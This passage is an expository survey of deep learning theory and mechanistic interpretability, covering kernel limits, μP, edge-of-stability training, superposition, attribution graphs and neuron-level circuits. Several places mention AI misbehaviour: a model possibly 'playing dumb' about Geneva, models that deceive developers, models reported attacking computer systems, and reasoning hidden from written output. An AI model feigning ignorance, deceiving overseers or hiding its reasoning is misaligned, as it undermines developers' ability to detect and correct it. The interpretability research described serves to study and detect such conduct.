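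The kernel also determines the order of learning. As in deep linear networks, gradient descent fits the strongest patterns first. In the two-point example, the sum of the two errors shrinks at three times the rate of their difference, because K(X, X) multiplies equal errors by 1.5 and opposite errors by 0.5.

Networks of ordinary width can come close to the infinite-width limit. Jacot and colleagues trained networks on four points of a circle, from ten random starts at each of two widths. Even with 50 units per hidden layer, the learned functions were spread out much as the theory predicts. Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for 131,072 steps, and found that the change in the kernel shrank roughly in proportion to 1/width.

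Size is a problem for this formula too when the dataset is large. With 50,000 training images, K(X, X) has 2.5 billion entries, and each output is a sum of 50,000 terms. The formula describes the learned function but not how the network computes it, since a network does not look up its training examples when it classifies a picture. The formula also does not explain why two photographs have a high kernel value.

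### Lazy training and feature learning

If K stays constant, the parameters have hardly moved. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) called this lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. They showed that its underlying cause is the scale of the output, and that width is only one way to bring it about.

The model α(w² − 1) has a single weight, w, which starts at 1, so its output starts at 0 and has to reach a target of 1. With α = 1, w has to grow to 1.41, and the slope of w² grows by 41% on the way. With α = 100, w only has to reach 1.005, and the slope changes by only 0.5%, so the model is practically linear over that range. Almost any model whose output starts near zero becomes lazy if its output is multiplied by a large enough number. The two-weight model with large starting values is lazy for much the same reason.

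In the lazy regime, a network's internal representations change very little from their random initialisation. Chizat and colleagues compared lazy and non-lazy training by training a larger "student" network on the outputs of a small "teacher" with three hidden units. When the student's starting weights were small, its units turned until they pointed in the same directions as the teacher's three, but when the weights were large, training was lazy and the units barely moved. The training loss was close to zero in both cases, but the lazy student did worse on new data.

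They also trained two standard image networks on CIFAR-10, once in the normal way and once with the output scaled up by ten million.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |

The lazy networks did not even fit their training data, so part of the gap has nothing to do with generalisation. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to a linearised model that learns extremely slowly in some directions. Another group had reached 77.4% accuracy with a lazy network designed to avoid the problem, and methods with fixed features and no deep training had reached 82% to 84%. All these results are below 90%, so the formula for lazy networks probably leaves out something that good image networks do.

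Simon and colleagues explain that theorists later found a second infinite-width limit without this defect. In the lazy limit, the final layer's weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the width n grows. If they shrink in proportion to 1/n instead, the other weights must move further to compensate, and the network learns features at any width. For some problems with artificial data, theorists have proved that networks that learn features need fewer examples than any kernel method. But no general formula like K(x, X)·K(X, X)⁻¹·y exists for these networks.

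The lazy formula may still apply to fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained large language model on a narrower task. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning is nearly lazy. The formula would give the change due to fine-tuning, but it takes the pretrained model's kernel as given.

### Corrections for finite width

Roberts and Yaida, whose book grew out of research with Boris Hanin, start from the lazy limit and correct it. They want the probability distribution of the trained function over all random starts, p(f*), for a given learning algorithm and dataset. They write it as a series in powers of 1/n, where n is the width:

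p(f*) = p₀(f*) + p₁(f*)/n + p₂(f*)/n² + …

The first term is the infinitely wide network, and they calculate the second, the 1/n correction. In principle, the function after training depends on the network's initial output and all of that output's derivatives. The calculation is manageable because most of these derivatives hardly matter. At infinite width, only the output and its first derivative count. The 1/n correction also requires the second and third derivatives, and higher derivatives contribute only at order 1/n² or smaller.

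Even this one correction restores much of what the lazy limit leaves out. The hidden representations now change with the data, and the learned function depends on the learning algorithm, as it does in practice.

The approximation's accuracy depends on the number of layers, L, divided by the width, n. With 10 layers of 1,000 units, L/n is 0.01, so the first correction is of the order of 1% and the next of the order of 0.01%. With 100 layers of 50 units, L/n is 2, and the series is useless. Networks of that shape behave chaotically and differ greatly from one random start to the next. Roberts and Yaida argue that most networks used in practice have a small enough ratio, partly because connections that skip layers allow greater depth.

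Most of their calculations are for plain layered networks, although they expect the method to extend to other architectures. They left their experimental checks out of the book, reasoning that readers can easily run their own, so the book doesn't show how closely the formulas match a trained network.

If the theory holds for a network, its builders can calculate the average output for an input and how much that output varies between training runs. They can predict the output of a particular run closely only when this variation is small.

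### Settings that carry over from small networks

The infinite-width theory has had one clear practical success, in choosing the learning rate and other settings. Trying many values on a model with billions of parameters is too expensive, so builders would like to find good settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one. Under the usual conventions this fails. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) describes a network with two hidden layers whose best learning rate shifted about tenfold as the width went from 256 to 8,192.

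The problem occurs in a simple linear network, f(x) = (V·U)x, where V and U are lists of n weights each. Under the usual conventions, the entries of U are about 1 in size and those of V about 1/√n, so the output starts at a moderate size. One gradient step changes V to V + kU and U to U + kV, where k depends on the data. The new output contains the term k(U·U)x, which is about nkx because U·U is a sum of n squares, each about 1. In a network 10,000 units wide, a single step can therefore multiply the output by thousands.

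The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, fixes this by starting V smaller and dividing its learning rate by n. The troublesome term becomes k(U·U)x/n, or about kx, at any width. With similar rules for the other layers, every layer learns at a moderate rate however wide the network is, and the best settings stay nearly the same.

The method worked on large language models. *Tensor Programs V* tuned the settings on a model with 40 million parameters and used them to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results for GPT-3 at that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the main training run. Settings that prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, do not carry over this way.

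Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not fully explain this success. Its proofs describe what happens as width goes to infinity, but builders benefit because the best settings stop changing at quite modest widths. μP specifies how to train a network so that it learns features, but it doesn't predict which ones.

### Training at the edge of stability

Much of the theory assumes infinitely small steps, but real steps are large enough to change the path. On a simple valley-shaped loss, ½Sx², with curvature S, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If η is 0.01 and S is 190, the factor is −0.9, so x jumps from one side of the valley to the other but gets closer to the bottom each time. If S is 210, the factor is −1.1, and each jump is larger than the last. Gradient descent can therefore settle only where the curvature is below 2/η, which is 200 here.

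*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reported that the largest curvature of the loss, called its sharpness, rises during training until it reaches 2/η, although the argument above suggests that successful training should keep it below that value. The parameters then begin to jump back and forth, and the loss goes up for a while. Then the sharpness drops, the jumps die down and the cycle repeats. Lowering the learning rate partway through training made the sharpness start rising again at once, until it reached the new, higher limit.

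*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) explains why training doesn't diverge. Suppose training can also adjust S in the loss ½Sx². The slope of the loss with respect to S is ½x², which is positive on both walls of the valley. So every jump also pushes S down, and larger jumps push it down faster. In a real network the sharpness depends on all the parameters, but the jumps have the same effect.

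Cohen and colleagues then averaged out the jumps to get an equation for a smooth path, which they call a central flow. Along this path, the parameters move downhill on the loss and away from high curvature. In tests on several kinds of network, the flow closely matched the smoothed path of actual training over thousands of steps. They also derived similar flows for RMSProp, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes.

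Builders now have a precise description of one effect of the learning rate, which is to limit curvature. The description covers only training that uses the whole dataset at every step, and nobody has yet found an equivalent for the small random batches of ordinary training. Cohen and colleagues derived the flows informally and rely on experiments to confirm them. They do not explain why the sharpness rises in the first place.

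A central flow is also no shortcut, because following it requires computing the network's gradients all along the path, much as training does. Builders who want to know what a particular network will compute might as well train it. They can use the flow to explain why two learning rates led to different weights, but Simon and colleagues list the effect of curvature on the learned features as an open problem.

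### Laws for coarse quantities

Researchers have found other regularities by measuring trained networks. The best known are scaling laws. Within a family of similar models, test loss falls as a power of model size, data and computing. With an exponent of 0.1, for example, a tenfold increase in size would cut the loss by about 21%, since 10^(−0.1) ≈ 0.79. Developers use these laws to decide how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data.

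Nobody can yet reliably calculate the exponents in advance for realistic cases. Simon and colleagues describe several candidate explanations, most of which appeal to structure in the data, but the exponents may also depend on the architecture and the optimiser. A law fitted to one family of models may therefore not hold for models trained by a better method.

Even a perfect scaling law would predict a network's loss but not the function it learned. Suppose two language models are tested on equal amounts of English and French. One has a loss of 1.5 on English and 2.5 on French, and the other has the reverse. They have learned different functions, but both have an average loss of 2.0, so the law cannot be used to distinguish them.

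Other regularities concern a network's interior. One, called neural collapse, appears late in the training of a classifier. The last hidden layer gives nearly the same activity for all examples of a class, and the averages for the different classes are equally far apart, so three classes form an equilateral triangle. Theorists have explained neural collapse for networks trained with a common loss function and a little weight decay.

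Another regularity, the neural feature ansatz, connects the first layer's weights W₁ with the learned function. It holds that

W₁ᵀW₁ is roughly proportional to the average of ∇f(x)·∇f(x)ᵀ

where ∇f(x) lists how steeply the output changes with each input, rather than with each parameter. If the output depends only on the second of two inputs, the right-hand side is zero except in the entry for that input, so the first layer's weights on the other input should be close to zero. The rule is inexact and only partly explained. Where it holds, researchers can tell from the first layer which combinations of inputs matter most to the network. They would still have to find out what the later layers do with them.

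### Complexity or opacity

Simon and colleagues expect all this work to grow into a single theory, which they call learning mechanics. They describe the central challenge as "not *opacity*, but *complexity*", since nothing in a network is hidden.

Their disagreement with Søgaard is partly about words. He defines a network as opaque if experts cannot explain it upon inspection, and complexity can be one reason they cannot. Both sides could accept that the weights are visible but that nobody can read them. However, Simon and colleagues think that complexity hides regularities which theorists can recover, as they did for gases, whereas Stein and Raidl suspect that some of the opacity of learning will remain whatever theorists do.

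The case for optimism depends on an assumption that Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, which is that a real network roughly approximates an infinitely large one, much as a weather model approximates continuous air with a grid of points. If that is right, results about infinite networks describe what real ones are approaching. Simon and colleagues admit that nobody has proved the hypothesis or even stated it precisely, but they say it would be refuted if finite size had a benefit, beyond saving computation, that nobody could get in any other way.

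Some sceptics point out that researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues answer that successful deep networks are fairly recent, that experiments on them require few resources, and that other sciences also took decades to mature. These answers give reasons to keep looking but no evidence that a theory exists.

In reply to those who think language models are far too complicated to explain, proponents of these theories concede that a full account will take a long time. They expect partial theories to be useful before then, and they cite μP and methods based on the neural tangent kernel that trace a model's outputs to its training data. This is a better answer, because the partial theories already work on large models. But these theories still concern how to train models and what data the models learned from, and builders can benefit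 from both without knowing what a model computes.

Other researchers want a theory of data instead of a theory of training dynamics. A network recognises dogs because photographs of dogs have something in common, and a theory that treats the data as random noise leaves out what they share. Simon and colleagues agree that the theory has to include the structure of the data, and say that both kinds of theory are necessary. So far, their solvable examples mostly use data much simpler than photographs or text.

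Another objection is that AI systems will understand themselves before people do. Simon and colleagues doubt that AI will solve the problem alone, and they expect breakthroughs to come from people working with AI. They add that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can follow themselves. Even if an AI system produced a correct theory on its own, people would still not understand their networks if none of them could follow it.

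Simon and colleagues largely agree with critics who say that a model's high-level behaviour is what matters and that theories of training are too fine-grained to capture it. They compare their own theory, learning mechanics, to physics. They compare the reverse engineering of trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They concede that learning mechanics alone will be "too low-level" to settle questions about meaning. As an example, they invite readers to write down a function that tells dogs from cats using pixel values. People built deep networks because nobody could write such a function.

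### The question about Geneva

A forum exchange illustrates this limit. In a well-known list of reasons to fear advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the matrices inside neural networks are opaque. The post *Deep neural networks are not opaque* replied with a summary of Roberts and Yaida's book, comparing a list of weights to a list of the positions of atoms in a gas. It argued that we don't fully understand a gas until we have derived the law that connects its temperature, pressure and volume, and that the book derives comparable laws for networks.

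A commenter then imagined that GPT-3, an early language model, names Geneva as the capital of Switzerland. The commenter could not see how the theory would help anyone tell from the weights whether the model believes this or is "just playing dumb". On this reading, Yudkowsky meant that we cannot find such things in the weights, while the post had shown only that a mathematical theory of training exists.

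The author conceded that the commenter might be right. When someone else asked what the theory does predict, the author's examples were how to scale the learning rate for different layers and what ratio of depth to width works best. Neither example concerns Geneva, and the theory, which describes how outputs vary across many random initializations, has no quantity that represents a belief.

In the lazy regime, theory might help indirectly, because the formula shows how much each training example contributed to an output, as with 0.67·y₁ + 0.27·y₂. If the answer "Geneva" came mostly from web pages that contain the same mistake, the model has probably learned an error. If it came from examples that rewarded wrong answers to easy questions, the model is more likely to be feigning ignorance. But GPT-3 learned its features from a vast amount of text, and the formula does not cover that kind of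 training. The training examples would also be only circumstantial evidence about what the model represents now.

The post's author had hoped that a theory of networks would at least supply the concepts for defining lying, and tried out one definition in the discussion. An agent that lies should not be surprised when the opposite of what it said turns out to be true, and information theory has a measure of surprise. But to use this test, someone would have to convince the model that this had happened, then separate its surprise at the event from its surprise at the wording of the question. The author thought this was probably a dead end.

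Another commenter was more hopeful about simple facts, writing that it seemed possible to find where a language model stores a fact in its weights and to tell whether it knows the fact or is merely parroting it. This would require examining the trained weights of one model, but not a theory of how training produced them.

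## The reply from reverse engineering trained networks

A trained network's weights determine every step it carries out, whatever training path led to them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore try to work out the trained network's mechanism directly. Their clearest success is reverse engineering a small network that learned addition modulo 113.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind today's language models. The network has about 227,000 parameters, and its input is two numbers, a and b, and an equals sign. An embedding turns each number into a list of 128 values, an attention step combines the lists, and 512 ReLU neurons process the result. The network then scores each of the 113 possible answers and outputs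 the one with the highest score.

Nanda and colleagues found that this network adds by rotating. To add 100 and 20 on a clock face with 113 marks, the hand starts at 0, turns through 100 marks and then 20 more, passing the top once and stopping at 7. The network does something similar at several frequencies. For a frequency k, it represents the number a by the cosine and sine of an angle that is k·a/113 of a full turn.

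One of its frequencies is k = 14. The number 100 is then at 1,400/113 turns, which is 44/113 of a turn once we drop the whole turns, or about 140°. The number 20 is at 54/113, or about 172°. The network combines the two angles with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B

Here that gives (−0.768)(−0.990) − (0.640)(0.139), or about 0.67. A similar rule gives a sine of −0.74, and together the two values fix the angle at 98/113 of a turn. The answer 7 is at the same angle, since 14 × 7 = 98.

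To score a candidate answer c, the network takes the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The right answer scores 1, the highest value a cosine can have. With k = 14 alone, the wrong answer 15 would score 0.998, because its angle is only 1/113 of a turn from that of the right answer. The network avoids such near-ties by adding up the scores from five frequencies.

| Frequency k | Score for 7 | Score for 8 | Score for 15 |
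|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The trained network weights some frequencies up to about 1.6 times as much as others, but the right answer still scores highest because every frequency contributes its maximum to that answer's score.

### Deleting parts of the network

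Nanda and colleagues found this pattern throughout the weights. Only six frequencies are strong in the embedding, and later steps use five of them. The weights from the 512 neurons to the scores reduce almost entirely to ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each of the five frequencies.

Patterns like these could be a by-product of some other mechanism, so Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations, in which researchers delete or replace part of a network and measure the effect.

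| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons by simple trigonometric formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activity | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Delete the ten directions from the neurons' activity | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network does worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers, which gives a loss of log 113, or about 4.73. It does better than the original network when everything except those directions is removed. This is strong evidence that the network relies on the rotations and on very little else.

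The explanation is not quite complete. The five-frequency formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores, and 79 neurons do not closely follow a single-frequency formula. The five-frequency formula also has a lower loss than the trained network, so it describes a slightly better adder. But it reduces 227,000 parameters to a method that fits in a few lines, which is what Lillicrap and Kording meant by understanding.

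The reverse engineering also took a lot of manual work on one small network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other training settings can lead to a different mechanism for the same task.

Multiplication modulo 113 seemed harder to explain. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on it used nearly all the frequencies, which suggested a less readable method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they had used the wrong mathematical tool. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so a network can multiply by adding exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 243, which is 17 modulo 113. Listing the numbers by exponent instead of by size shows that the network again uses only a few frequencies and the same kind of rotation. The weights had looked disorderly only because researchers had listed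 the numbers in the wrong order, so a failed search for a short description is weak evidence that none exists.

### A mechanism that forms before the test score improves

The rotations help explain the training path, though researchers did not need the path to find them. The network memorised its training sums long before it could do sums it had not seen. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

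Nanda and colleagues measured two quantities on copies of the network from earlier in training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the scores, so it falls as the rotations improve. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed. Memorised answers survive the removal because they are spread over all the frequencies, so excluded loss rises as the network comes to depend on the rotations.

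For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was building the rotations while its answers to new sums were still poor. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised answers faded and the test loss dropped suddenly. Weight decay seems to have caused this change, because the rotations need smaller weights than the memorised list. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never showed this sudden drop in test loss.

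For 8,000 passes, then, a change was visible in the weights but not in the test score. This is a good argument for looking inside networks, although Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies to track only because they had already analyzed the finished network. They could not have predicted when the test score would jump.

### More features than neurons

In the addition network, most neurons work with a single frequency. In larger networks, researchers often found neurons that respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic. For years the leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons.

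Suppose a layer has only two neurons and has to represent three features: wheels, fur and writing. It could give each feature its own direction, 120° from the other two:

wheels = (1, 0), fur = (−0.5, 0.87), writing = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can read a feature by multiplying each of the two neurons' activities by the matching number in that feature's direction, adding the products and applying a ReLU. If a picture shows only fur, the activity is (−0.5, 0.87). The reading for fur is 1, and the readings for wheels and writing are both −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. The layer therefore reads all three features correctly for this picture, although there are only two neurons.

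If the picture shows both wheels and fur, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each feature is 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well only when features seldom occur together, which is true of most things a language model has to represent. For example, hardly any sentence mentions both Dallas and rabbits.

Reading one neuron at a time does not work when features are in superposition. The first neuron has the same activity, −0.5, for fur and for writing, so its activity alone cannot distinguish them. A list of the pictures that produce that activity would look like an arbitrary mixture.

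### Replacement parts and their errors

A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes the activity x of a layer and computes

a = ReLU(W·x) and x̂ = D·a

where a is a much longer list than x, with one entry for each candidate feature. Training adjusts the weights W and D to make x̂ close to x, with a penalty for every active entry in a, so that only a few are active at a time. For the two-neuron layer, the rows of W could be the three directions above. A picture of fur would then give a = (0, 1, 0), which anybody can read.

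An autoencoder describes a layer's activity but not what the layer does with it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used transcoders, which learn to produce a layer's output from its input through a similar sparse list. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later one. They could then replace a language model's neurons with the transcoder's features and trace how one feature affects the next.

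A good deal is lost when features replace a model's neurons. Researchers trained a transcoder with 10 million features on a language model with 18 layers. With these features in place of the neurons, the modified model's top choice for the next token matched the original's in only 50% of tests. The tests excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure. The features reproduced the layers' outputs with an average error of 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, the error was 21.7% even with 30 million features.

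To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms, called error nodes, to make up the difference. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words. The repaired model gives exactly the original's output, but only because the corrections force it to. The match is therefore no evidence that the two models work in the same way. As with distillation, a perfect imitation could still have a different mechanism.

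Changing a feature and comparing the effects in the two models gives better evidence. One layer later, the effects are reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean they point in the same direction). They differ more in later layers.

Even with a perfect list of features, we might not be able to interpret the connections between them. As an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread explains, features that share neurons are also joined by weights that do nothing useful. In the two-neuron layer, such a connection produces the reading of −0.5 for wheels when only fur is present. Someone looking only at the weights might conclude that the network uses fur as evidence against wheels.

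### Attribution graphs

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these methods on Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each prompt they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the active features with arrows showing how much each feature contributes to the others and to the output.

When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. It might have memorised the answer, or worked out that the state was Texas and then found the capital. The graph contained the second route, from features for Dallas to features for Texas and then to Austin, as well as a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin.

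Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain that result.

This is close to what the commenter on GPT-3 and Geneva asked for. If a model gave the wrong capital while features for the right capital were active, we would have some reason to suspect it was playing dumb, though the features would not show why.

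In another test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". It ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing these features at the line break changed the ending, but changing them at other points had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning features in about half the poems they examined.

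The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those cases, they write, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the failures have known causes. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph linked the answer, B, to a feature that marks the correct option, but it did not show how the model determined which option was correct. That step happens in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. In another case, the model refused a request, in scrambled spelling, for malicious software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and nobody could trace why the model refused.

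Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They therefore group related features by hand, which takes time and depends on their judgement.

Even simple arithmetic involves many features in a large model. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses several methods in parallel. Some features estimate the total, while others act like a lookup table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, and together they give 95. The 18-layer model has 2,931 features that matter for adding two-digit numbers, compared with the five frequencies of the addition network. Ameisen and colleagues found overlapping shortcuts instead of a single procedure, much as Lillicrap and Kording would have expected.

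Arithmetic is also one of the few areas where researchers can check a feature's label against every possible input. When Ameisen and colleagues did so, they found many mistakes. For example, they had labeled a feature for "6 plus 9" as a feature for any sum ending in 5. They expect labels for vaguer concepts, such as subtly different ways of refusing a request, to be worse.

### Models trained to have readable circuits

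In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI object that explanations based on replacement parts may partly reflect the abstractions researchers chose. They instead trained models whose weights are mostly zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others and has less opportunity to take part in unrelated tasks.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI experiment finds that sparse models could give AI builders the tools* reports the experiment's main result, that circuits cut out of the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary models with a similar loss. Each circuit is made of individual neurons and channels and covers a whole task, whereas an attribution graph covers one prompt. Gao's post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which shares its title with the paper on the experiment, adds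 that many of the circuits are small enough to draw on a whiteboard.

According to the same post, such models are extremely expensive to train and run, and developers will probably never train their leading models this way. The result shows that a network can do simple language tasks with readable circuits, but not that existing models, which had no such restriction, do them in the same way.

A weight with a clear role in closing quotations may also do something else in other text. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* therefore tests descriptions of individual weights on the whole range of training text instead of on one task.

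### The case for reading neurons directly

In 2026 several groups questioned whether autoencoders were necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that ordinary neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders, and that a circuit of about 100 neurons is enough to control whether a model's verbs agree with their subjects.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further that October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, where he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. He had helped find the circuit that introduced the idea, in which an image network appeared to store a car feature among neurons for dogs. He now thinks this interpretation was a mistake, because no later neuron uses the combination that was supposed to represent the car. He also knows of no other published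 circuit of this kind.

Cammarata's alternative is that a neuron starts by detecting one thing and later comes to detect related things as well. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to detect "diy", and ended up also detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence of letters. Anyone who saw only the final list might think it arbitrary. If he is right, the items on such a list are related, and researchers can find the relation by studying how the neuron developed.

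In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, he estimates that, counting positive and negative activity separately, about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated study he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. But he says the percentages depend on how much weak activity one counts and what one regards as a single job, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

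Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea more systematically on a newer Qwen model. When they deleted the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity on each input, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. That increase is modest but not trivial. If loss scales as model size to the power −0.1, making the model about a quarter smaller would raise its loss by the same amount.

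They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied, then gave the description to another model, which could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The comparison was with random text, and telling real cases from near misses would be harder. In a stricter test, they deleted a neuron and replaced its strong activity with values that a model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

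These results weaken the claim that nobody can read neurons one at a time. They don't rule out superposition, since Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and the small activations they deleted may still matter for rare inputs. Cammarata and most of the team behind the tests share an employer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership.

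Knowing what each neuron responds to also doesn't fully explain how the network works. Tigges and colleagues trace how neurons affect one another in particular circuits, but nobody has yet combined such circuits into an account of a whole language model.

### Complete explanations or useful tools

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for such an account. In their survey, Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, which seeks a complete understanding of a model's mechanisms, from pragmatic interpretability, which seeks methods that help with a particular problem. They also doubt whether current methods can handle the most serious failures, such as a model that deceives its developers.

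Neel Nanda, who worked out the addition network, now favours the pragmatic approach. In December 2025 he and his colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned away from ambitious reverse engineering. They wanted to work directly on problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI, choose those where their skills are especially useful, and measure their progress by experiment. Measuring progress this way is an advantage, because a team that builds a detector for some kind of bad behaviour can count how often it works, whereas it is hard to say how much of a language model anybody has understood.

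Anthropic's team has made a similar change. It had long aimed to break models down completely into interpretable parts, but Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year it has concentrated on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. It did so partly because models have misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved.

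Another reason is that developers may soon learn less from what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers would then have to inspect a model's internal activity to learn what its text leaves out.

One such method is the Jacobian lens. It estimates how small changes in a middle layer would affect the model's later output, averages these estimates over many texts, and uses the average to translate the layer's activity into concepts. For the question about Dallas, a good lens should list Texas at some middle layer, but it would not explain how the model got from Dallas to Texas. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report preliminary results from a version that finds such intermediate steps more reliably, partly because it discards groups of activity that give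 poor readings.

Anthropic introduced the lens that July in a paper that found Claude has a small set of internal representations it can report on and reason with. According to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, much more processing happens automatically beneath them.

The best argument for the ambitious programme is that developers can test a detector only on failures they already know how to produce. A lens that finds Texas in a thousand geography questions may miss a kind of plan that nobody has thought to look for. A complete account of the mechanism would include that plan, just as the account of the addition network covers sums that nobody has tried. Gao and colleagues pursue such an account with small models, and Cammarata thinks that large models are much closer to having one than researchers had feared.

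Nobody can yet give a complete account of a model that people actually use. Developers who must decide now whether to release one can choose only between partial explanations and imperfect detectors. Lindsey still lists longer-term basic research on how models think and generalise among the priorities of Anthropic's team.

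## Do separate training runs learn the same function?

Reverse engineering even a small network takes a lot of work. The results carry over to a second network, trained with the same architecture and data but a different random start, only if it learns the same function. If it does, the training path matters little, and a theory can describe what any such network learns. Simon and colleagues cite biases and representations shared by many models as part of their evidence that such a theory is emerging.

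Training runs that follow the same recipe usually end with similar error rates, and they agree on most individual test examples. They can differ a good deal on unfamiliar kinds of input, and networks sometimes reach the same answers by different mechanisms.

### Networks found by guessing

One way to test whether the training path matters is to find a network's weights without following one. In 2023 Chiang, Ni and colleagues, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tried a method they call guess and check, in which a computer draws every weight at random and tests the network on the training data. If the network gets any example wrong, it is discarded and the computer draws a new one. Each draw is independent of the earlier ones, so nothing steers the search towards a good solution.

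*Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang's slides on the experiment, describes small image classifiers with more than 10,000 parameters. Each had to distinguish two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, given 2 to 32 training examples. Some settings of the weights classify all the training examples correctly and all 10,000 test examples incorrectly. Yet the networks with guessed weights did well on the test examples, and about as well as networks trained by gradient descent with the same training loss.

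Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis to explain this. Under this hypothesis, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that do well on new data take up much more of the parameter space than those that do badly, so almost any method of finding a fit will probably find one that does well on new data.

However, the comparison holds only between networks with the same training loss. Most guessed networks classify their training examples correctly by a narrow margin, so their loss is relatively high. According to the slides, gradient descent would do much better if the comparison included all the networks, regardless of loss.

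Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found another problem when they repeated the experiment with 2,000 networks of each kind, all of which correctly classified 16 pictures of the digits 0 and 7. The guessed networks averaged 82.8% on the test and the trained ones 83.6%. But the trained networks had started with unusually large weights, between −1 and 1. With smaller, standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%.

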